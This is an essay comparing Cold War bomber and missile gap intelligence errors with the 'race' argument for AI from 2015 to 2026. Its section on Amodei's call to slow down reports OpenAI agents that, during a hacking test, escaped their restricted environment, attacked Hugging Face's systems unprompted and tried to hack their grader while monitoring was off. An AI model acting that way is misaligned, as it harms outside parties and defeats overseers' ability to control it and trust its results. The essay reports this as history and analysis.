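In 1955 the Soviet Union displayed its new jet bomber, the Bison, at an air show. About ten Bisons, probably all that existed, flew past the stand, turned round out of sight and flew past again in a different formation. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, foreign observers thought they had seen at least 20. Some of any air force's planes are always out of service, so analysts reckoned there might be 40.

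The analysts took the display as a sign of a crash programme. Between 1955 and 1957 they forecast 700 to 800 heavy bombers, but Garthoff reports that the Soviet Union never had more than 150, plus about 50 that it used as tankers. Because they knew little about Soviet factories, the analysts had tried to work out how many bombers a country planning to attack the United States would want. In a March 1956 estimate that the CIA reprints, they admitted that they had relied partly on "judgments of how Soviet leaders may assess their future requirements", and that they could not be confident the Soviet Union would have the forces they described.

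The public debate was less careful. In May 1956 *U.S. News and World Report* asked, "Can Soviets Take the Air Lead?", and the government sped up production of its own heavy bomber, the B-52. That summer American U-2 spy planes began flying over the Soviet Union. Their photographs of aircraft factories helped the CIA bring the forecasts close to reality by 1958. By then, according to *Are you really in a race?*, the United States had more than 2,500 bombers. The scare does not explain all of them, because the fleet included the B-47, which had entered service before anyone in the West saw a Bison.

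### How the missile gap arose

Before Sputnik, US intelligence agencies were roughly right about when the Soviet Union would have operational ICBMs. From 1954 to early 1957, they expected the first in 1960 or 1961, and Garthoff gives 1961 as the actual date. After the Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik in October, the agencies brought the date forward to 1958 or 1959, which Garthoff calls a "somewhat panicked reaction". In December, they forecast 100 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1959 and up to 500 by mid-1961.

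The tests were good evidence that Soviet engineers could build an ICBM, but much weaker evidence of how many the Soviet Union would make. American rockets had just failed, however, and few people in Washington wanted to assume the number would be small.

On 7 November 1957 a committee of outside experts gave Eisenhower the secret Gaither Report. He had asked for advice on civilian shelters, but the committee warned him of a coming missile gap that would leave American bombers exposed on their airfields. Khrushchev encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, by Bird and Bird, lists this kind of deception among the causes of the missile gap, along with Soviet secrecy, biased American analysis and the real success of the Soviet tests.

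### Why the Air Force's figures were the highest

The Soviet Union largely stopped testing ICBMs for a long period in 1958 and 1959. Air Force intelligence concluded that the missile had passed its tests and was going into service. The CIA, the Army and the Navy correctly thought that Soviet engineers had run into trouble.

In 1960, the agencies all greatly overestimated how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would have the following summer. According to the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), the army and navy expected 50, the CIA 150 and the Air Force 200. The Soviet Union had four in 1961. For the middle of 1963, the army and navy expected 200, the CIA 400 and the Air Force 700. Garthoff says the number levelled off at 209 between 1963 and 1965.

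These differences match the services' interests. The Air Force operated the American ICBMs and wanted more of them, while the Army and Navy competed with it for money. But the CIA was not buying missiles, and its forecast for 1961 was still nearly forty times too high. Robert McNamara, who became secretary of defence in January 1961, thought the Air Force had misread the data in good faith.

The agencies also disagreed about what the Soviet Union wanted. In February 1960 the majority judged that Soviet forces were meant mainly to deter an attack. The Air Force dissented, arguing that they were just as likely to be for "outright military conquest". In December the Air Force warned of a critical period of 24 months in which Soviet leaders might use their advantage to make the United States choose between war and retreat. The Cuban missile crisis came within that period, but Garthoff attributes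 it to Soviet weakness, and the Soviet Union backed down.

### The 1960 election and McNamara's discovery

Someone leaked the Air Force's estimate to Congress, and John F. Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in his presidential campaign. Eisenhower answered in his last State of the Union message, in January 1961, that the bomber gap had always been a fiction and that the missile gap showed "every sign of being the same".

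McNamara's first task was to measure the missile gap so that he could close it. In the WGBH interview *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, he recalled finding within three or four weeks that the gap favoured the United States. By his figures, the Americans had about 6,000 strategic warheads, most of them on bombers, and the Soviet Union had about 300. He told a group of reporters this, thinking he was off the record, and they rushed out to file the story. The next day Republicans asked, perhaps as a joke, for the election to be rerun.

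McNamara also remembered that the CIA had agreed with him. It may have agreed about the overall balance, but its latest forecast then was that the Soviets would have 150 ICBMs by the summer, far more than the United States had. He was probably mixing up what he knew in February with what the satellites showed later in the year.

### The photographs and the estimates of 1961

American satellites began photographing the Soviet Union in August 1960, but the official estimates did not reflect the photographs until a year later. In June 1961 the agencies still put Soviet strength at 50 to 100 ICBM launchers. A memorandum from later that summer, which the State Department has published, called this "probably too high" and reported that opinions ranged from "a few" launchers to 125.

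The estimate that ended the missile gap is dated 21 September 1961. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) reproduces it with some passages still secret. The agencies now put the number of Soviet ICBM launchers at 10 to 25 and expected 75 to 125 by mid-1963. They explained that the first Soviet ICBM was powerful but too cumbersome to deploy widely, and that Soviet leaders had probably decided in about 1958 to build only a few and wait for a better model. The Air Force disagreed, putting the current number at about 50 and expecting 250 by mid-1963.

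The agencies could be fairly confident because they had good intelligence on more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. Each new site would have about eight launchers, so the 200 missiles the Air Force had forecast for that summer would have needed about 25 sites. If the sites were spread evenly, a search of half the area should have found about twelve. The analysts had found five confirmed or possible sites, some of them unfinished. They might easily have missed one or two more, but not enough to hold hundreds of missiles.

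On 21 October Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, gave a speech to tell the Soviet government that the United States had seen through the bluff. Khrushchev had withdrawn an ultimatum over Berlin four days earlier, and *Are you really in a race?* suggests that he took the speech as a deliberate humiliation. It also describes the largest nuclear test in history, on 30 October, as part of the Soviet response, which is unlikely because Khrushchev had announced the test before Gilpatric spoke. The speech may still have added to Khrushchev's reasons for sending missiles to Cuba the next year, since shorter-range missiles could reach American cities from there.

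### Ellsberg and the four missiles

Daniel Ellsberg had helped write Gilpatric's speech. In 1958 he had joined RAND, a research organisation that worked mainly for the Air Force, where nearly everyone was trying to prevent a Soviet surprise attack. He worked seventy-hour weeks in his first summer. He later turned down a generous pension plan because he did not expect to live long enough to collect it.

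In his memoir, *The Doomsday Machine*, Ellsberg writes that he learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union had "exactly four" ICBMs, all at Plesetsk in the north, while the United States had about forty. Both the number and what it implied about Soviet intentions shocked him. He reasoned that the years from 1959 to 1962 were Khrushchev's only chance to disarm the United States with a surprise attack, and that Khrushchev had not made the effort. Ellsberg concluded that the Soviet Union was probably not bent on world conquest as Hitler had been.

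Garthoff confirms the number, but it does not match the estimate in which Ellsberg is supposed to have found it. *Are you really in a race?* dates the discovery to the estimate of 7 June 1961, which gave 50 to 100 launchers. Even in September the official range was 10 to 25, though that estimate included the possibility that the Soviet Union might be able to fire from only "a few launchers", at its test range and perhaps at Plesetsk. So Ellsberg had the right figure but probably learned it from later evidence, or from someone who drew a bolder conclusion from the photographs than the one in the estimate.

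His inference about Soviet aims is reasonable but incomplete. A government planning an early attack would probably have built the clumsy first missile in large numbers. But a government that wanted a large force and was in no hurry would also have waited for the better model. The September estimate still concluded that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred ICBMs as soon as practicable.

### A thousand Minuteman missiles

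The American build-up continued after the missile gap had disappeared. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in underground launchers, 656 missiles on submarines and about 600 long-range bombers. The forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons. McNamara (1967) said in his "Mutual Deterrence" speech that 400 of these, if they reached the Soviet Union, could destroy a third of its people and half its industry.

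McNamara gave several explanations in his interview with WGBH. One was that a missile ordered in 1962 would take five to seven years to reach the field, so he had to plan against the Soviet force of the late 1960s. He based the order on what he called the "most probable worst case". Carl Kaysen, a White House adviser, thought that about 400 Minutemen would be enough. McNamara assumed that Kaysen had planned for the most probable case instead, and conceded that Kaysen might have been right.

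McNamara also faced pressure to buy many more missiles. In 1962 he and Kennedy visited a missile base in California with the general in charge of the bombers and missiles, who began a sentence with "when we get the 10,000 Minutemen". Kennedy asked him to repeat it, then checked with McNamara that they were not ordering 10,000. The head of the Air Force had cut the general's request to 3,000, and McNamara had recommended 1,000. Congress also kept pressing McNamara for more, so 1,000 looked moderate by comparison.

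McNamara said he had deliberately set a very high standard for deterrence. He was certain much less destruction would have deterred Soviet leaders, so the United States "bought and maintained a much larger force than we needed".

In the 1967 speech he mainly blamed inadequate intelligence, saying that the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans. He still defended the original decision as "necessitated by a lack of accurate information" (quoted in Weapons and Warfare).

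This is only partly convincing. By the autumn of 1961 McNamara had good information about the missiles the Soviet Union already had, but he did not know what force it would have in 1967, and perhaps nobody did. According to the September estimate, there was a good chance that Soviet leaders had not yet decided, in which case more photographs could not have revealed their decision.

Planning for the worst case can also feed the security dilemma. Suppose two countries each try to have 50% more missiles than the other, to be safe. If the first country starts with 200, the second builds 300, the first goes to 450, the second to 675 and the first to about 1,000. Soviet planners could watch the American force grow after 1961, and their country had to back down over Cuba in 1962.

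### Wohlstetter's rebuttal

In 1974 Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist who had been one of Ellsberg's senior colleagues at RAND, attacked the idea that American overestimates had driven the arms race. His article in *Foreign Policy*, "Is There a Strategic Arms Race?", compared the forecasts that secretaries of defence had given Congress during the 1960s with the forces the Soviet Union later deployed. He found that the Pentagon had repeatedly forecast too few ICBMs, submarine missiles and bombers, and that often even the top of its range was too low.

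Wohlstetter did not deny the missile gap error, but he argued that people had generalized from it and ignored the next ten years, when the forecasts were too low. If fear of an exaggerated threat drove American policy, the forecasts the United States was building against in that decade should have been inflated. He also noted that American spending on strategic weapons had been falling. McNamara's recollections give this some support, since he put the number of American strategic warheads at about 6,000 at the start of the 1960s and about 4,800 near the end.

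The declassified record supports Wohlstetter on the forecasts. In 1965 the agencies expected the Soviet Union to have 514 to 582 ICBM launchers in U.S. fiscal year 1968, which began in July 1967. McNamara thought this too low and raised it to between 600 and 700 in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*. *Moscow Sees Nuclear Parity* (2016), the text of a 1968 broadcast, cites his last report to Congress, in which he said that the Soviet force had more than doubled in a year and passed 700. In June 1969 the agencies agreed that Soviet nuclear forces were growing faster than they had expected a year before, according to Papers Past's *Soviet Nuclear Intentions*. An estimate held by The Black Vault gives a total of 1,527 launchers in October 1972.

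The CIA's own historians acknowledge in *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72* that analysts in the 1960s underestimated Soviet ICBM deployment by about as much as they had overestimated it in the 1950s. The historians attribute the underestimate to analysts' failure to see how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or overtake the United States.

They add that the later errors were a much smaller share of the Soviet force. The forecast for 1961 was 500 ICBMs, and the true number was four. An error of the same size in 1972 would have been about a third of the force. The later errors were also less dangerous, because the United States already had well over a thousand protected missiles. In 1969 the agencies judged that the Soviet Union would still be unable to destroy enough of them to prevent retaliation. The agencies also counted existing missiles reasonably well, and the CIA's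 historians found that the agencies' forecasts for the next year or two were more accurate than those for several years ahead.

Defenders of the arms-race explanation can also argue that the two sets of errors are connected. On this view, belief in the missile gap helped to produce the 1,000 Minutemen, the Minutemen gave Soviet leaders a reason to build, and American analysts then underestimated the Soviet build-up because they did not expect a reaction. The dates fit this account, but a wish to match the United States does not explain why the Soviet Union kept building until it had 1,500 missiles. That excess is the best evidence for Wohlstetter's view that the Soviet Union had aims of its own.

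### Whether the errors lean one way

The table sets the main forecasts beside the results.

| Subject | Forecast | Result | Estimate of Soviet strength | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First atomic bomb | 1952 or 1953 | August 1949 | Too low | Weapons and Warfare for the earlier date |
| Heavy bombers, forecast in 1955–57 | 700–800 | 150 at most, plus tankers | Too high | Garthoff |
| Medium bombers, forecast in 1954–57 | About 700 by 1958 | More than 1,400 by 1960 | Too low | Garthoff |
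| ICBMs, forecast in December 1957 | Up to 500 by mid-1961 | 4 | Too high | Garthoff |
| ICBMs, forecast in June 1961 | Up to 400 by mid-1964 | 209 | Too high | Garthoff |
| Medium- and intermediate-range missiles, forecast in 1960 | 250 launchers by mid-1961, then steady | 709 by 1964 | Too low | Garthoff |
| ICBMs, forecast in 1965 | 514–582 in fiscal 1968 | More than 700 by early 1968 | Too low | McNamara; *Moscow Sees Nuclear Parity* |

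On this evidence, governments can underestimate their rivals as well as overestimate them. While the agencies imagined hundreds of ICBMs, they missed most of the missiles that the Soviet Union was aiming at Europe and Asia. Garthoff attributes this to their assumption that the other side thought as they did. American planners cared most about weapons that could reach the United States, so they expected Soviet planners to put those first. As late as 1963 the agencies admitted to "difficulty understanding the Soviet rationale" for so many shorter-range missiles. Soviet leaders saw an obvious reason for them in the American bombers and missiles based near their borders.

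Some estimates were wrong only because the agencies were slow to revise them. For most of the 1950s, American intelligence agencies put the Soviet armed forces at between 4 and 4.5 million men. The real number rose to nearly 6 million in 1952–53 and then fell, so the estimate was first much too low and later much too high. When Khrushchev announced in January 1960 that he had 3.6 million men, the official American figure was 4.3 million. The CIA made the military services justify their numbers, which they often could not do, and the agencies accepted that Khrushchev was telling the truth.

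Most of these errors came from assumptions about what Soviet leaders had decided to produce. The agencies often had a fair idea of what Soviet industry could produce but very little idea of those decisions. After the surprise of 1949, they tended to assume the worst about weapons that could reach America. They may have become too wary of doing so after the embarrassment of 1961, though that is a guess about their motives.

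The two largest overestimates both concerned a new weapon that could strike the United States, at a time when analysts could not see the factories or launch sites and the service supplying the highest figures wanted a similar weapon. People are also most likely to make the race argument under these conditions, so there is reason to discount forecasts made under them. It is harder to say how much, because the agencies that expected 500 missiles were largely the same ones that had underestimated the Soviets in 1949, when they had just as little direct evidence and expected no Soviet bomb until 1953.

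## How the argument has been made for AI, 2015 to 2026

When people first applied the race argument to AI, the rival was an American company, and China later took its place. Since then, executives and officials have used the argument to support new laboratories, export controls and weaker safeguards. In 2026, they used it on both sides of a dispute about slowing AI development.

### Google as the first rival

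On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investment firm Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start "a Manhattan Project for AI", and thought he could recruit many of the top 50 or so researchers. He suggested that a non-profit could hold the technology for the world, while the staff earned what a start-up might pay them.

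The email is part of the record in *Musk v. Altman*, Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI, the laboratory that grew out of this exchange. Internal Tech Emails reproduces the text in *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, and The Tech Emails Files lists it among the case documents.

Altman borrowed the name of the Manhattan Project but little of the reasoning behind it. Frisch and Peierls had described a specific harm, a German bomb that Britain could not answer. Altman did not say what Google would do with AI or how close it was to building it. He argued, as Teller had about the hydrogen bomb, that somebody was bound to build it, so the only open question was who. But even a technology that is bound to arrive may be decades away, and a well-funded new project can make it arrive sooner.

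When Musk testified in April 2026, he traced his fear of Google to a 2015 meeting with Larry Page, its co-founder (Fortune, 2026). Page predicted that AI would bring utopia and, by Musk's account, called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. Musk told the court that OpenAI existed because of that remark. He was a party to the case and was recalling a conversation from eleven years earlier, so his testimony is weak evidence of what Page believed. The emails are better evidence that Google was the rival the founders had in mind.

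In another early email, Altman wrote that the mission would be "to create the first general AI" and use it to empower individuals. But the fear of one company controlling such a system could apply to whichever company built it first, including OpenAI. In 2017 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, wrote to Musk that he shared the concern that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind laboratory, "could create an AGI dictatorship". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means a system that can do any intellectual work as well as people.) For the same reason, Sutskever objected to a structure that would have let Musk take control of OpenAI.

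In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a careful project with similar values if it came close to AGI first. The promise followed from the original argument, since OpenAI had no reason to race against the right people if the danger was that the wrong ones would build AGI.

### The founding case for Anthropic

Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains the reasoning as he now sees it. He thought that the risks of AI depended heavily on how people built it, and that a careful company could lower the overall risk by developing safety methods that others would adopt, attracting people who cared about safety and telling the public about the dangers.

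Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top", which is meant to work through imitation. He denies that it means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few such conversations, the other companies nearly always become more interested in the practice.

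Anthropic has also used the more familiar argument, in which the rivals are less careful companies and hostile states, to justify having a company at the frontier at all. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, it described its position as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers who focus on safety should be at the frontier. That September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers".

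Amodei says a company has the most influence over the others when it leads, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". The writer Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence in order to run its race to the top, and is encouraging others to do both. He points out that Amodei thinks a company can set an example from second place. That weakens the case for being first, though not for staying close to the front.

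Amodei wrote these explanations at least five years after the founding, so they are better evidence of how he defends the company now than of what persuaded its founders in 2021.

### China becomes the rival

In Washington, meanwhile, the Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how a general concern about people misusing advanced AI turned into a concern about China in particular in 2021 and 2022. The American government then set out to help American companies build AGI and to slow China down, starting with broad controls on chip exports in October 2022.

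In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, asked for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to acquire AGI. It wanted the government authorised to sign long contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also asked the defence secretary to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in American defence procurement. The National Security Council had given the ICBM similar priority in 1955. The commission wanted a national crash programme to compete with China, whereas Altman had imagined a non-profit whose technology would belong to the world.

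Two months later, on 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed nearly as well as the best American ones and had apparently cost much less to develop. The release made China look like a much more capable rival, and Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry.

Amodei argued that DeepSeek's release made export controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago". In an interview with ChinaTalk, he said that Anthropic had regarded DeepSeek as probably the most capable Chinese developer for over a year. The news for everyone else, he said, was that one Chinese company had joined the three to five American ones able to make models at or near the frontier. DeepSeek was strong evidence for the first premise of the race argument, that the rival can build the technology, but had less bearing on what the Chinese government intended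 to do with it.

After the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Anthropic listed "the need for democracies to keep the lead" first among the subjects for the next summit. It expected AI to amount to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027, and by 2030 at the latest.

In a submission to the White House that March, OpenAI cited DeepSeek as evidence that the American lead was narrow and shrinking. It argued that the race would effectively be over if Chinese developers could train on any data they liked while American companies could not rely on copyright exceptions. OpenAI was now using the argument to support its position in a commercial dispute with authors and publishers. In July the Trump administration titled its AI plan *Winning the Race*.

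### How a reason to build became a reason to release

A government can build a bomb and keep it in storage, but an AI company that wants to stay at the frontier has to keep selling models to pay for chips and staff. If a competitor releases a similar model with weaker safeguards, the company may start to think that its own safeguards drive customers away without protecting anyone.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a clause for this situation. The framework sets out what OpenAI must do before releasing a model that could contribute to severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model with "High" capability significantly increases an existing danger, and one with "Critical" capability creates a new kind of danger. OpenAI may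 not release either until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

The clause applies if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that such a release could raise the risk for everyone and "limit the degree to which we can reduce risk using our safeguards". If it can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust its own safeguards in that area on three conditions:

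- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of 15 April, makes its main point in the words "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of that sentence and sought a response from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. The full clause is less permissive than the quoted words suggest. It does not allow OpenAI to simply match a careless competitor or to lower its safeguards in secret.

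Still, the competitor's safeguards determine how far OpenAI's can fall. Suppose one could score safeguards from 0 to 100, with OpenAI at 80 and a rival at 30. The third condition would let OpenAI go down to 31. If the rival then dropped to 10, the limit would be 11. The first condition, which OpenAI itself judges, is supposed to prevent this, but it becomes easier to meet as the rival's model becomes more dangerous. Once anyone can get help with a cyberattack from one unprotected model, a second adds less to the total risk.

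Competitors can also affect the decision through the ordinary review. When the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI staff, decides whether safeguards are good enough, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" among other factors. The group can therefore take a rival's behaviour into account without using the clause, and the framework requires a public acknowledgement only when OpenAI uses the clause.

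The clause is an example of the relative-risk argument. The rival could be any developer, including an American one, and the argument now supports weaker safeguards.

The April 2025 wording was still in use when the debate about slowing down began. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document for Californian and European law, says the older Preparedness Framework will continue alongside it. The newer document uses the model's risk level and a safety margin to decide whether to accept a risk, and does not mention competitors in that part. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI said on 18 August it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, shows that the company was still applying it, and judged Astra to be its first model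 with Critical capability in cybersecurity.

Later that month OpenAI said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. OpenAI was writing a framework for this. Such a rule would apply well before release and depend on evidence about the developer's own system.

### Anthropic's case for a long lead

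Anthropic used the race argument mainly to support restrictions on China. Testifying for the company before a Senate committee in December 2025, Chhabra (2025) said that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most significant controllable factor that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap with the United States. He also said the Biden administration had acted too slowly to extend the American lead.

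Amodei gave his reasons in an essay the next month. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes passages in which he called China the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI and wrote that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me". Euronews (2026) quotes his view that blocking sales of chips and chip-making tools was "perhaps the most important single action we can take". He placed AI companies themselves in the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments, since they control the data centres and can influence millions of users, and admitted that this was awkward for the head of an AI company to say.

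Anthropic's *2028*, published on 14 May 2026, is the fullest version of the argument. It compares two futures. In one, the United States tightens export controls and stops Chinese companies from "distilling" American models, which means training their own systems on those models' outputs. By 2028 the United States leads by 12 to 24 months, and democracies set the rules for AI. In the other, China catches up using American chips, and authoritarian governments can automate repression that used to need large numbers of police and officials.

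Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model as an example of why a short lead could matter. The model could find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks without human help. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone fixed the flaws. This harm is more specific than any in Altman's email, and it depends on a lead of months, as the fear of a German bomb did.

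The company also argued that a long lead over China would make AI safer. If China were close behind, it said, companies would feel pressure to release models without proper testing, and governments might hesitate to regulate. It thought talks with China about safety would go better from a position of strength. It objected to the word "race" because the competition has no finish line, but it also urged democracies to adopt AI faster and said there was limited time to secure the lead.

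Anthropic had a commercial interest in these policies, since export controls and a ban on distillation would hold back its Chinese competitors. The Air Force had a similar interest in high estimates of Soviet missiles. Such an interest is a reason to check the claims, but it does not make them false. Anthropic had also given up business in September 2025 by barring majority Chinese-owned firms from using its models, wherever they were based.

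In a June 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that Mythos Preview had proved that AI models are tools of "global and national strategic consequence". The Decoder described the essay as Cold War logic, in which democracies cooperate with each other and use supply chains and export controls to shut out autocracies.

### The call to slow down

Three months later Amodei proposed that the whole industry slow down. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote. Under this proposal, which he called pacing, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

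He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He thought that this process, if left alone, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

The second was an incident at OpenAI. A large group of its AI agents, during a test of their hacking abilities, broke out of their restricted environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had told them to attack it. They also tried to hack the software that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with the same faults might take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic had seen similar, less severe incidents, and he wanted every frontier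 company to act as if the OpenAI incident had happened to it.

In 2023 many people, including Musk, signed an open letter calling for a pause. Amodei still thought that proposal had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He compared research on those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. By 2026 the models could deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could make good use of the extra time.

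His plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same sort of access that employees have, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help because some forms of coordination might be illegal without it. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

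Amodei argued that the United States could keep its lead under coordinated pacing. Whether it could depends on how much each side slows down. If American companies are 12 months ahead and move at three-quarters of their possible speed while Chinese companies do not slow down, the Americans make nine months' progress in a year and the Chinese make 12. The lead then shrinks by three months a year and is gone after four years. But Amodei hoped for "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels. If only the Americans slowed down, one extra year would use up the entire 12 months, and in May Anthropic had described the real lead as "at least several months". So the plan works much better if China slows down too, whether by agreement or because it cannot get chips.

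Altman and Musk publicly agreed with Amodei, according to *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026). Musk was partly returning to his 2023 position, although he had founded his own AI company that same year.

OpenAI had its own reasons to reconsider. Its new monitoring, which was meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour, had not been running on the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated the model's abilities. OpenAI then paused training for about two weeks and made the monitoring compulsory for its most capable models, although the monitoring added about a fifth to the computing cost.

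### "Whoever wins AI wins"

Trump responded to Amodei's call on Sunday 13 September, at his resort in Doonbeg, Ireland. Asked whether the industry should slow down or face regulation, he said the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins". Superville and Tang place his remarks one day after the call, while Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, places them two days after.

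Trump accepted that there might be some guardrails but gave no details. He blamed the warnings on "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen", and suggested that winning would itself help deal with the risks. The next day, Chitwood (2026) reported his view that the only guardrail the country needed was "a strong and smart president".

Trump's case, like Truman's question about the Soviet hydrogen bomb, was almost entirely about the rival. He dismissed the risks that American work might add, the same risks that had changed Amodei's mind. It is hard to see why winning would remove those risks. The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to a leading company in the country already ahead, and a longer lead over China would not have stopped them. A lead could give American companies time to fix such faults, but only if they slowed down to do so.

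In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) wrote that Trump treated AI as a contest with China and that his allies thought the AI companies' warnings were exaggerated or self-serving. With Congress divided, she considered significant safety legislation or global cooperation unlikely before a major incident.

Limited cooperation came sooner. Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, made a state visit to Washington later in September, and the White House announced steps towards a hotline for the two countries to report incidents. Amodei welcomed these steps and the encouragement of further cooperation. A hotline could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. It would not slow either country's work, so Trump could accept it without giving up his view that the winner takes everything.

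At the end of the month six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the name Trump now prefers for AI. It mainly covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary and not legally binding (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Amodei, Musk and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, attended the meeting, along with the heads of Google, Meta and the chip-maker Nvidia.

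Amodei later said the accord supported steps like the embedded evaluators he had proposed. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that Trump used the same occasion to support building more data centres. Trump had agreed to more checks on AI companies but still wanted them to build as fast as they could.

### The proposals of October and November

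In October OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* endorsed "pacing the frontier" through joint action by the laboratories, government measures that change their incentives, and international collaboration. On 29 November, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety rules for advanced AI* (2026), the company published a more specific proposal by Altman and Brockman. They wanted limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards worked at each agreed level before going further, and the first test would be whether people could still monitor what the system was doing.

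OpenAI used a form of the race argument to explain why its proposed safety rules had to be shared. A laboratory that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors, according to the summary in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), and OpenAI said its own pause had set it back in this way. If every laboratory has to meet the same test, none falls behind by being careful. The proposal did not specify the exact threshold or what a developer would have to do to pass.

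Amodei's November essay went further into legislation and proposed five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. He still rejected a halt as infeasible and undesirable. His first reason was that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also cited the benefits of AI and his belief that people could build it safely.

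He restated the third step of his plan as cooperation with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Mowshowitz agrees with him that the United States has other ways to restrain China besides building as fast as possible, and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. This makes the two policies compatible in principle. The Chinese government may well disagree, since it would be negotiating about safety with a country that was trying to keep it behind.

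### What changed and what did not

The table lists the main statements in order.

| Date | Speaker | Rival | What the argument was meant to justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2015 | Altman | Google | A new non-profit laboratory |
| 2021, as Amodei explained it in 2026 | Anthropic's founders | Less careful companies and authoritarian states | A company at the frontier that focuses on safety |
| November 2024 | The congressional commission | China | A national crash programme for AGI |
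| January 2025 | Amodei | China, after DeepSeek's release | Stricter export controls |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Any developer with weaker safeguards | Adjusting its own safeguards |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | The Chinese Communist Party | Export controls and a lead of 12 to 24 months |
| September 2026 | Trump | China | Refusing to slow down |
| November 2026 | Amodei | Authoritarian states | Slower progress, but no halt |

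The argument became more serious when the rival changed from Google to China, because a state, unlike Google, has an army and a police force. The race also became harder to end. OpenAI's charter allowed for a rival that it could trust and help instead of racing. American officials are unlikely to make the same allowance for the Chinese government, so a race against China has no equivalent stopping point.

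Altman's conclusion changed more than his premise. In 2015 he thought nobody could stop AI, and concluded that someone better than Google should build it first. In 2026 he still thought a company that held back alone would lose out to its competitors, but he concluded that all the companies needed common rules. The practical difference was that by 2026 some competitors were willing to say they wanted such rules too.

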